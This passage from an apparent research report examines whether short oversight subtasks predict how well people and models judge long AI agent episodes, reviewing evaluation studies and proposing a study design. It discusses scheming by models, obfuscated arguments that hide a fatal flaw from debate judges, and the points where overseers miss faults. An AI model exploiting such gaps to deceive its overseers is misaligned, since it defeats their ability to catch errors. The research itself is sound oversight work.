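Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *Pace*, went further and tested predictions for models left out of the calculation. They used 14 models, four agent benchmarks and 19 cheaper benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Their method selects the short questions that best track performance on an agent benchmark, then uses regression to predict a model's score from its answers. The predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average. The method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent benchmark.

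Short questions can predict both how well models perform on longer tasks and how they rank. But the method needs results from the longer tasks first, because it uses other models' scores on the agent benchmark to select the questions and weight them. An oversight team with no long episodes would not have the scores needed to do this.

The longer tasks in these studies weren't very long, either. Brown and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench, and Song and colleagues included a version of it among their four targets. Each SWE-bench task is a single bug fix, which is the kind of work ChainSWE uses as a short stage. A ten-step test can predict how well an agent fixes one bug, but that doesn't show that its results on one bug fix predict how well it would do on a week of development.

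*Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports a less encouraging result. Scheming here means pursuing goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users, by deceptive means if necessary. Apollo first tested models for abilities that scheming seemed to require, such as reasoning about themselves and about what other people know, and later tested for scheming more directly. The earlier tests had low to medium power to predict the later results. Their easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were unhelpful or misleading.

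Apollo Research concluded that this was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions and recommended measuring the ability of interest directly where possible. Its study wasn't about task length, and the later tests measured models' inclination to scheme as well as their ability. But it is a warning about choosing proxies by intuition, because Apollo Research chose abilities that seemed necessary, whereas Song and colleagues selected questions that had already predicted other models' scores. A team that writes short oversight tasks without any long episodes to compare them with has to rely on intuition in the same way.

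### Task length as a guide to difficulty

Researchers may know how long a task takes people without knowing how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

The first is about how far the relationship extends. Across METR's software tasks as a whole, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that earlier work found a much weaker relationship for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also see no reason for the pattern to continue beyond about 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply, so a line that fits short and medium tasks well is weak evidence about much longer ones.

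Researchers can have a good scale for comparing models and still be wrong about how long a task each model can complete. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into hours of human work. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. But when they converted the scores into hours with their better-fitting curve, the horizons of several weaker models changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

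METR's ratings of how messy its tasks are support the same conclusion. In its original time-horizon study in 2025, METR rated tasks on 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy test, such as unstated success criteria, surroundings that change while the agent works, and irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. Results on the tidy tasks therefore reflected the rate of progress fairly well but overstated what models could do in messier conditions.

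### The right order and the wrong level

A correlation shows whether the agents that do better on short stages also do better on whole tasks. It doesn't measure how far their scores fall, so short-stage results can rank agents correctly and still greatly overestimate their scores on whole tasks, as with the critic in the earlier example.

That happened in ChainSWE. These are the results for agents that kept their full conversation history while working on each bug:

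| Model | Bugs fixed from correct code | Bugs fixed with inherited changes | Whole chains completed with inherited changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% | 49.0% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 64.8% | 45.1% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.5% | 40.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 43.0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.8% | 41.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 36.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.8% | 29.6% | 5% |

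Models' results when starting from correct code correlate at 0.91 with their results on inherited code and at 0.97 with the share of chains they completed. These correlations are partly due to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did far worse than the other models, and fall to 0.86 and 0.88 without it. But the models fixed 29% to 41% fewer bugs when they inherited their own changes than when they started from correct code, and none completed a quarter of the chains.

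The ranking was less reliable among models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked third on correct code and fifth on inherited code, though score gaps this small could be due to chance. Oversight methods may also perform similarly, and a high correlation across agents that range from weak to strong is weak evidence that short tasks can distinguish two similar methods.

The short test also has to use the same agent as the long one. Jin and colleagues list each model's score on SWE-bench Pro, one of the sources of their bugs. Those scores correlate at only about 0.2 with the same models' results on inherited code. That figure is very uncertain because it covers only seven models, and the scores may come from agents with different software or settings. Still, the comparison suggests why Peng and colleagues insist on testing exactly the same system on short and long work.

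ChainSWE also contains something closer to a comparison of oversight methods, because each model used three ways of managing its conversation. One kept the full history, another replaced older parts with a summary once the conversation grew long, and the third had separate AI agents view and edit files. Averaging over the seven models gives these results:

| Way of managing the conversation | Bugs fixed from correct code | Bugs fixed with inherited changes | Whole chains completed with inherited changes |
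|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 61.3% | 40.8% | 17.0% |
| Summary | 62.4% | 37.6% | 18.7% |
| Separate agents | 53.2% | 31.2% | 15.1% |

Separate agents did about 8 points worse than full history on short stages and remained the worst choice by every measure. The difference between full history and summaries was much smaller, and which did better varied. Summaries did 1.1 points better than full history when starting from correct code, 3.2 points worse on inherited code, and slightly better on whole chains. A team could have relied on the short stages to rule out separate agents, but not to choose between full history and summaries.

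A few long results could help correct the level of predictions from short stages, as they do in Pace, but a correction that fits one method may not fit another. Agents with the full history fixed about 33% fewer bugs when they inherited their own changes. With the same reduction, agents with summaries would fix 41.5% of bugs on inherited code, about 4 points above their actual result. This error is larger than the difference between the two methods.

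## Whether people who judge short pieces well also judge long episodes well

In the studies of agents, results on short stages often ranked the agents correctly but overstated how well they would do on longer work. The same may be true of overseers, though for different reasons. An agent gets worse over a long run partly because it builds on its own mistakes, whereas an overseer usually arrives at the end and has a long record to read in little time. We need to know how a longer record changes the overseer's job, and whether a short subtask can include those changes.

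### How the job changes with length

The agent discussed earlier assumed that blank entries in hospital records meant the patient had no symptoms. Suppose an overseer has to judge that run from its full record.

| What changes | In the hospital example | Can a short subtask reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | The assumption takes up one line in hundreds of pages | Yes, if the overseer still has to search for the fault. Not if the team shows them the relevant passage |
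| Linking distant events | The line matters because of a claim in the final report | Partly. The team can show both passages together, but it has then made the link itself |
| Noticing what is missing | The agent never checked what a blank meant | Only if the missing check belongs in the piece the overseer sees |
| Tiring and losing vigilance | By the third hour the overseer is skimming | Not with one subtask. A long session of subtasks can tire people too, but without a single story to follow |
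| Combining partial verdicts | The overseer has small doubts about four steps and must accept or reject the whole | Partly. The team can supply a list of verdicts to combine, but they aren't the overseer's own |

Even a ten-minute task can include a search, so what a short subtask leaves out depends a lot on how the team made it, as well as on how long it takes.

An overseer who judges parts well can still misjudge many whole episodes when their verdicts on the parts are combined. Suppose each episode has 20 parts, and an overseer wrongly objects to 5% of the sound parts and spots 90% of the faulty ones, with each mistake independent of the others. Half the episodes are sound, and the other half have one faulty part. If the overseer rejects every episode in which they object to anything, they catch 96% of the faulty episodes but also reject 64% of the sound ones. If they reject only episodes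 in which they object to at least two parts, they reject 26% of the sound episodes but catch just 58% of the faulty ones. Under either rule, they are right about 66% of the episodes, even though they are right about 95% of the parts.

A longer run also gives people more chances to step in. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reviewed finished work, but they also set limits before the agent started, planned with it and watched it run. Most short subtasks test only how people review finished work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The interviews didn't measure how often this misled them, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers.

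### Judging a whole through its parts

The research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only part of an argument can together judge the whole, using arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

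Each judge saw one step at a time, without the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. At least four people judged each step. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false. Ought collected 2,722 of these judgements and concentrated on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
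|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step at a time of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose a separate cut-off for each row after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as they could while keeping more than 80% of acceptances correct. With another plausible cut-off, the step-by-step method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Ought also says the results don't show a significant difference between the last two rows.

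Judges accepted true claims at a low rate partly because the rule was to reject an argument if any step was weak. The longer arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If judges approved each step of a true claim's argument 81% of the time, independently of the other steps, they would approve the whole argument about 42% of the time, which is the rate in the table.

The mistakes on false claims are more informative about oversight. In 8 of the 9 false claims that got through, judges didn't notice that some key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which could mean teenagers or immature adults. Clues elsewhere in the review showed that they were older, but the second expert couldn't fit those clues into a short quotation. A judge who had read the whole review would have been much more likely to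 notice them.

Splitting the work also introduced errors. Judges rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who had built the arguments contributed substantially to 8 of those rejections. A team that cuts long episodes into subtasks could make similar mistakes, and would need expert time to find them.

Ought didn't have a comparison group judge each complete argument, so we can't tell how much the splitting itself reduced accuracy. The texts were also only about a page long.

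In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related approach on whole books. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People demonstrated and compared summaries of one portion at a time, so they could supervise the model without reading the whole book.

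The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, averaging over 100,000 words each. People who had read the full book rated its summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% received a 5.

Feedback on parts occasionally produced a good summary of the whole book, but usually the result fell short. Wu and colleagues noted that the summaries often read like lists of events, which can be accurate line by line and still miss what the book is about. But the models were weak by current standards, so it's hard to know how much of the shortfall came from judging the work in parts. The experiment also measured the quality of the summaries, not the accuracy of the people supervising them.

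### When every step looks acceptable

Ought's judges could in principle have found the faulty step if they had been more careful or had seen more of the text. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case, which it calls the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the argument is wrong but nobody involved can say where.

Researchers ran debates between people about physics questions and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to cheat. For instance, requiring explicit claims stopped debaters from being evasive, and allowing cross-examination stopped them from changing what they had meant. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

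Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number, RSA-2048. Mathematical tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater argues that it has no such factors by picking a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who can't factor the number doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than the test. They found it harder to tell honest arguments about physics from dishonest ones.

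They also describe how to make such arguments. The debater picks a claim that sounds reasonable and would be true about half the time even if the conclusion were false, then uses it to support the conclusion. After the debater does this enough times, some of the claims are probably false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

Judging a whole from a sample of its parts is a serious problem when one bad part can ruin the whole. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, and one wrong step makes its conclusion fail. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding that step. If the conclusion failed only when 20 steps were wrong, the judge would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. Barnes and Christiano make the same distinction, and suggest trusting an argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

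An overseer could do very well on short subtasks here and still judge whole arguments no better than chance. Suppose half of the 200-step arguments are sound and the other half have one bad step. An overseer who approves everything would be right about 99.75% of the steps but only 50% of the arguments. The earlier upper limit on missed faults doesn't help, even though every fault lies within a single step. In the flawed arguments, this overseer misses one bad step in 200, an error rate of 0.5% per step, so the upper limit is 200 × 0.5%, or 100%.

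The pieces may not even have reference verdicts. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from experience with similar cases. An expert might therefore know that a long episode's conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step failed. A team that graded only pieces could not record that judgment.

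It's unclear how often agent runs are like this. An obfuscated argument usually needs someone to build it, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide results in their agents' research. Overseers can also test an agent's code by running it, which they can't do with an argument about an iceberg. The problem seems most relevant to long analyses with few outside checks and to agents that are trying to mislead.

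Debate theorists have since worked on this problem. Earlier theory assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with far more. But obfuscated arguments could still arise in debates that split a hard question into easier ones.

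The same researchers proposed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, in 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true without having to find the flaw. If one step in 200 is wrong and nobody knows which, the estimator can call every step 99.5% likely and still put a low probability on the conclusion. The prover then has to show that some of those estimates are wrong, which is hard without knowing where the flaw is.

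The guarantee applies to stable arguments, those whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Dishonest debaters can no longer win through obfuscation, but honest ones may be unable to establish a true conclusion that has no stable argument. We don't know how many important conclusions lack a stable argument. The theory also assumes that the judge is reliable on the small questions, and it doesn't cover how people behave when they are tired or in a hurry.

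Experiments with people could test whether well-trained judges who study a debate closely get the answer right nearly every time, and not just whether debate beats a baseline. A few difficult debates could be enough to show that they don't.

### What people miss when they oversee agents

In two recent studies, people oversaw real or simulated agent work. Neither study used long episodes, but both show how much can go wrong in short ones.

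In *Looks Fine to Me*, each of the 36 participants asked a coding agent to write six Python functions. Two of the six had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The researchers traced where the others went wrong:

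| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The function had a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
| They checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Their check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognized the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two without a targeted check.

The largest drop came when people checked the wrong thing. In one task, a function meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would reveal this defect. The participant had to think of testing a charge with an equal refund to see whether the total was zero. When people had evidence of a defect in front of them, they recognized it 30 times out of 35.

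This suggests that finding the problem can be harder than judging it, even when the work is one short function. A team could include some of the difficulty of long episodes in ten-minute subtasks if it doesn't tell overseers where to look. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the choice of defect may matter more than modest differences in length.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to deal with the defect. Asking overseers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to decide which verdicts an expert should check.

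Participants may also have become less vigilant after seeing correct work. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they saw one correct piece of work in between. The second group contained just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, it would matter a good deal for long episodes, where an overseer may read hours of competent work before reaching the fault. Subtasks presented in random order wouldn't show the effect unless the team looked for it.

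*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three 12-person studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once during a one-hour session. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate, which only three participants noticed. None of the three got the right answer.

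The second study compared summaries of finished runs. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. On wrong answers, people were least accurate (39%) with a flowchart of the process and most accurate (65%) with a list of requirements and assumptions. However, each kind of summary came with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

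The third study is the best controlled. Participants judged finished answers with the original interface and with a new one that linked a list of requirements to the agent's record. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and averaged just under four. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of 2 verdicts out of 48.

More worryingly, the averages reported for different kinds of answer imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Both extra correct verdicts came from accepting correct answers that people had previously rejected. Participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. When they found an error, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271.

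Longer records won't necessarily make overseers less accurate, though. Participants in the second study often used the agent's overall process to find mistakes, and some struggled when the list of requirements separated the facts from the order of events. One said that an early error would make them distrust everything after it. A short subtask removes these clues along with the distractions, so some faults could be harder to catch than in the full episode.

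### Models as judges of long records

The largest recent tests of judging long records use models in place of people. These tests can show which parts of the job are difficult, but we shouldn't assume that people and models lose accuracy in the same way, because people get bored after an hour and models can run out of space for text.

In AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues tested eleven models on recordings of people doing computer work. A typical recording had 121 steps, and the longest had 358. Annotators recorded themselves following two similar instructions, and the researchers swapped the recordings to create failures that looked like finished work. In one failure, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the person had drawn a pentagon and then completed every later step correctly.

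The researchers sorted the recordings into a hard part and an easier part by how often three other models misjudged them. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the record, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the hard part and 92.6% on the easier part. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.) Length doesn't explain much of this gap, because the median recording had 122 steps in the hard part and 118 in the easier one. A team that picks long episodes to make oversight difficult may therefore end up with easy ones.

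The evidence was spread through the recordings. A model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing. Inspection tools, which let a model choose what to look at, raised GPT-5.5 from 68.6% to 80.9%, but a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, did better when it received the whole record (77.6%) than when it had to search through it (70.4%).

Lù and colleagues didn't measure how accurate people would be at the same task, or how often independent reviewers would agree, but their review process suggests that confirming a success is difficult. Reviewers dropped 327 of the 850 recordings in which someone had set out to follow the instruction, because they couldn't resolve their concerns about them. The 15 minutes per recording mentioned earlier covers only the check on the mismatched pairs. Two other stages of review added 2.9 hours per recording, so 15 minutes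 is a poor estimate of the time an expert would need to judge a long record from scratch.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of length. In one test, models read 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and cite the evidence for it. On average, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in 42% of the longest third. A typical session in the longest third was about nine times as long as one in the shortest third.

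This is consistent with evidence being harder to find in longer records. But each third contained different sessions, and people may give agents harder work in longer sessions. The fall from 67% to 42% therefore reflects any other differences between the sessions as well as length.

Sun and colleagues also tested a method that groups related actions and links them to the original evidence. In the longest sessions, it raised the score from 42% to 53%. Finding more evidence didn't always mean understanding it better. For one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the method increased the share of sessions with a correct citation from 54% to 58%, but slightly lowered the scores for describing the decision and for the quality of the evidence as a whole. The researchers gave five examples of the method prompting an agent to disclose problems to its user, but didn't test whether people who used the method made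 better decisions.

### The missing comparison

A search for this report found no study that varied the length of an agent's episode while keeping the overseers and the oversight method the same. This is the central gap in the evidence. The two studies of people overseeing agents varied the type of defect or the interface, and all their tasks were short. Ought varied how much of an argument people saw, but the arguments were always about a short review. Sun and colleagues compared short and long records, but the judges were models and the two groups of records covered different work.

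We can't tell whether people who judge short pieces well also judge long episodes well by comparing results across these studies. Participants dealt with 39% of silent defects in one study and caught 54% of wrong answers in the other, but the people, the work and the definition of success all differed. Even if one of the studies had used ten-hour episodes, we wouldn't know how much of the difference was due to length.

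We don't know whether people who judge short subtasks well would also judge long episodes well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Programming skill would presumably help with a longer program too. But patience and a good sense of what to check first may matter more over several hours, and a team that selected overseers by their results on short subtasks wouldn't be selecting for those qualities.

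The same uncertainty applies to oversight methods. The 7-point transfer bias in the critic example is invented, and there is no published measurement to replace it. We don't know whether the real bias would usually be positive, as in that example, or negative, as it was for the search tool.

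## How a study could test the prediction and divide the budget

A team could measure transfer bias by testing the same oversight methods on short subtasks and on long episodes. It first has to decide what the subtask results should predict.

Short subtasks could predict how methods rank, how large the oversight effect is, or how accurate overseers are. In the critic example, they predicted only the ranking correctly.

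A team can correct some errors of this kind. If every method loses 15 points of accuracy on long episodes, the oversight effects stay the same. If every effect shrinks to a third of its size, the ranking stays the same and the team can divide the effects by three. But a correction works only if it is about the same for every method, so the study has to measure how much it varies across methods.

### What makes a good surrogate

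A surrogate is an easier or earlier measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. For example, cancer researchers may measure tumor size instead of waiting years to see how long patients live.

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, explains that he required a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. For example, once researchers know how a patient's tumor responded, also knowing which drug the patient took should not improve their prediction of survival.

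Short subtasks would fail this condition for the search tool in the earlier example. The tool made no difference on short subtasks but doubled the share of faults that overseers caught in long episodes.

Prentice's condition is hard to meet and to check. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers his criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, researchers had trouble verifying the condition in a single trial, mainly because of too little data. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates.

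Buyse and other statisticians developed an alternative that uses many trials and separates two kinds of association. Across individuals, patients whose tumors shrink may live longer, perhaps only because their disease was milder. To judge a new drug by its effect on tumors, researchers need an association across trials, in which the drugs that shrink tumors most also extend life most.

In an oversight study, the overseers correspond to the patients and the oversight methods to the drugs. Suppose overseers who score 10 points higher on short subtasks score 8 points higher on long episodes. A team might then expect a critic that adds 10 points on short subtasks to add 8 on long episodes. But if the scores are associated because skilled people do well at both, the critic's real effect on long episodes could be 3 points, or negative. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and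 Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that unmeasured factors such as skill can lead researchers to overestimate long-term effects, even when a treatment works entirely through the short-term outcome.

The team therefore has to compare results across several methods. With only two, it would have one effect measured on short subtasks and one on long episodes, and could not tell a general relationship from a coincidence.

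### Combining several short measurements

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They use older data to estimate how the measurements predict the outcome, then apply that relationship to a new experiment. Their method rests on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: no hidden factor affects both who receives the treatment and how they do. An oversight team can ensure this by assigning overseers to methods at random.
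- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measurements, which is Prentice's condition.
- Comparability: the measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment. For example, the relationship between short and long accuracy would have to be the same for a new critic as for earlier oversight methods.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where the true effect was known. Over nine years, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They used data from three other places in California to estimate how people's first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted their employment over the full nine years. They then applied this to Riverside and estimated an effect of 6.1 points. If they had assumed that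 the effect in the first six quarters would last, they would have estimated 11.7 points.

The choice of short measurements mattered a lot. An index based on only the first quarter gave an estimate of 1.1 points, and the surrogacy assumption clearly failed when the index covered three quarters or fewer. Athey and colleagues knew this only because they had the nine-year results. They recommend building a library of surrogates that researchers have checked in several studies.

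An oversight team could build a similar index from short tests of recognizing a fault, finding it in a record and connecting distant passages, but it would need results from long episodes to set each test's weight. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning an index from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. With six methods tested at both lengths, a team could reasonably estimate one or two weights.

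### What online companies have found

Online companies have far more experience with this problem than oversight researchers do. Their experiments usually last days or weeks, but the companies care about effects months later. Sigerson and colleagues report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. There are exceptions, particularly when a change affects the quality of what users see. When Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Participants also thought the simplest surrogate, the short-term version of the outcome itself, was often hard to beat. For an oversight team, this suggests trying shorter versions of real episodes before an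 elaborate index.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the 14-day predictions identified only between 65% and 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Agreement can be high mostly because both find no effect, so an oversight team should also report how often short subtasks identify the methods that help.

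A short measurement may also need calibration before it is useful. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to choose policies for a company's customers. When the surrogate index included more than the first month of data, the effects estimated from it were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. But policies that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

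This experience makes it more plausible that short subtasks can rank oversight methods, but it is only an analogy. The companies followed the same kind of behavior for longer, whereas an overseer's job in a long episode is different from the job in a short subtask.

### Designing the study

The team should choose methods that work in different ways, such as reading alone, a critic, a debate and a search tool. It should also include some methods that did badly on short subtasks. Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies tend to stop unpromising experiments early, so they have little evidence about whether poor short results predict poor long ones. An oversight team that ran long tests only on the methods that did best in its short tests would never discover the search tool's benefit.

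To match the short subtasks to the long episodes, experts could first grade whole episodes and mark where any fault lies. The team could then present each fault at several lengths, such as two pages, twenty pages and the full record. It would also need excerpts without faults, or overseers would learn that every excerpt contains one. Some faults won't fit in the shorter excerpts because they depend on distant parts of the record. The team should count these, since they limit what short subtasks can measure.

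Results at several lengths are more informative than results at two. Wang and colleagues, whose work on failures in longer tasks came up earlier, tested agents on simulated robot tasks at four lengths. These are their average success rates over three runs:

| Model | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 variant | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

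Most of the decline came at the first increase in length, so a study that tested only the two longest versions would have found a much smaller drop. Wang and colleagues also found more variation between runs at intermediate lengths, so those lengths may need more cases. These results are about agents, and overseers' accuracy may fall in a different pattern.

The team should assign overseers to methods and lengths at random, and no one should judge both an episode and an excerpt from it. It should also report how much time overseers spend. Twenty subtasks at ten minutes each give an overseer more than three hours, so a one-hour limit on the whole episode would change the time available as well as the length of the record.

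Because expert errors shrink the measured oversight effect, they can create a false transfer bias. If experts err on 5% of short subtasks and 20% of long episodes, a true effect of 10 points at both lengths would look like a transfer bias of 3 points. To avoid this, the team needs some second opinions at each length.

Peng and colleagues recommend that researchers declare how they will divide a task and calculate its expected success before running the whole task. An oversight team should likewise record its predicted ranking, effects and accuracies before seeing any long results. Otherwise, the team could choose whichever kind of prediction turned out best.

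### A horizon residual for overseers

Peng and colleagues designed the horizon residual to compare agents' success on whole tasks with predictions from separate stages. A team could adapt it to overseers, although this version is only a proposal and needs testing. For each oversight method, the team would predict the share of faulty episodes that overseers should catch, based on their results on short pieces, and compare it with the share they actually catch:

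Oversight residual = ln(predicted catch rate / observed catch rate)

The invented figures from the earlier search-tool example show how to interpret it. For simplicity, each faulty episode has one fault, and overseers raise no false objections.

| Method | Predicted from short pieces | Observed in long episodes | Oversight residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 90% | 36% | 0.92 |
| With critic | 99% | about 40% | 0.92 |
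| With search tool | 90% | 72% | 0.22 |

Reading alone and the critic have the same residual, so results on short pieces correctly predict that the critic catches 1.1 times as many faults. The search tool has a much smaller residual, so its ranking on short pieces is wrong. How much the residual varies between methods therefore matters more than its size, because a large residual that was equal for every method would not change their ranking.

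The team should do a similar calculation for sound episodes, because overseers could catch every fault by rejecting everything. It also has to state in advance how verdicts on pieces combine into a verdict on the whole episode. For example, it could count an episode as rejected if the overseer objects to any piece.

To help explain the residual, the study could add a condition in which overseers receive the full record with the relevant passage highlighted. If they caught 90% of the faults, most of the loss in the ordinary condition would come from failing to find the passage. If they still caught only 36%, the cause would more likely be fatigue or difficulty in seeing what the passage meant for the whole episode.

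The residual could also depend on where the team makes its cuts, so the team should repeat the calculation with other reasonable divisions. Peng and colleagues recommend that domain experts write or review the divisions, which takes expert time before any grading begins.

### What the study would cost

Suppose the team tests six methods and gives each one its own 20 long episodes. At 5 hours per episode, grading takes 600 expert hours. If accuracy is around 70%, the standard error for each method is about 10 points. If the team also gives each method its own 400 short subtasks, grading those takes another 600 hours, and the standard error for each method is about 2.3 points.

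Suppose that accuracy on short subtasks perfectly predicts accuracy on long episodes, and that the methods' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance error still weakens the correlation the team observes. Real differences between methods account for only about 49% of the variance in measured accuracy on long episodes (10² / [10² + 10.2²]) and about 95% on short subtasks. The expected correlation is the square root of the product of these shares, √(0.49 × 0.95), or about 0.68.

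A weak correlation could therefore be noise. With six methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and this study would have only about a one-in-three chance of reaching that level, even though the short results predict perfectly.

Sharing cases between methods helps much more than adding expert hours. The next table shows the correlation the team should expect if short results predict perfectly, depending on how much the methods truly differ. It uses the earlier assumption that two methods' results on the same case have a correlation of 0.4.

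| Design | Expert hours | Methods' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points | Standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes and 400 subtasks for each of six methods | 1,200 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| The same 20 episodes and 400 subtasks for every method | 200 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The same 120 episodes and 400 subtasks for every method | 700 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

A team with only 200 expert hours can do slightly better than one that spends 1,200 hours on separate cases. It can also test more methods without more expert time. With 12 methods whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 200-hour study would have about an 85% chance of finding a significant correlation if short results predict perfectly. It would need many more overseers, and its conclusions would rest on just 20 episodes, which could easily include no example of a rare fault.

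A significant correlation would show only that results on short subtasks have some predictive value. The team would still need to report the average drop in accuracy and how much that drop varies between methods. One very poor method could also inflate the correlation, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the ChainSWE results.

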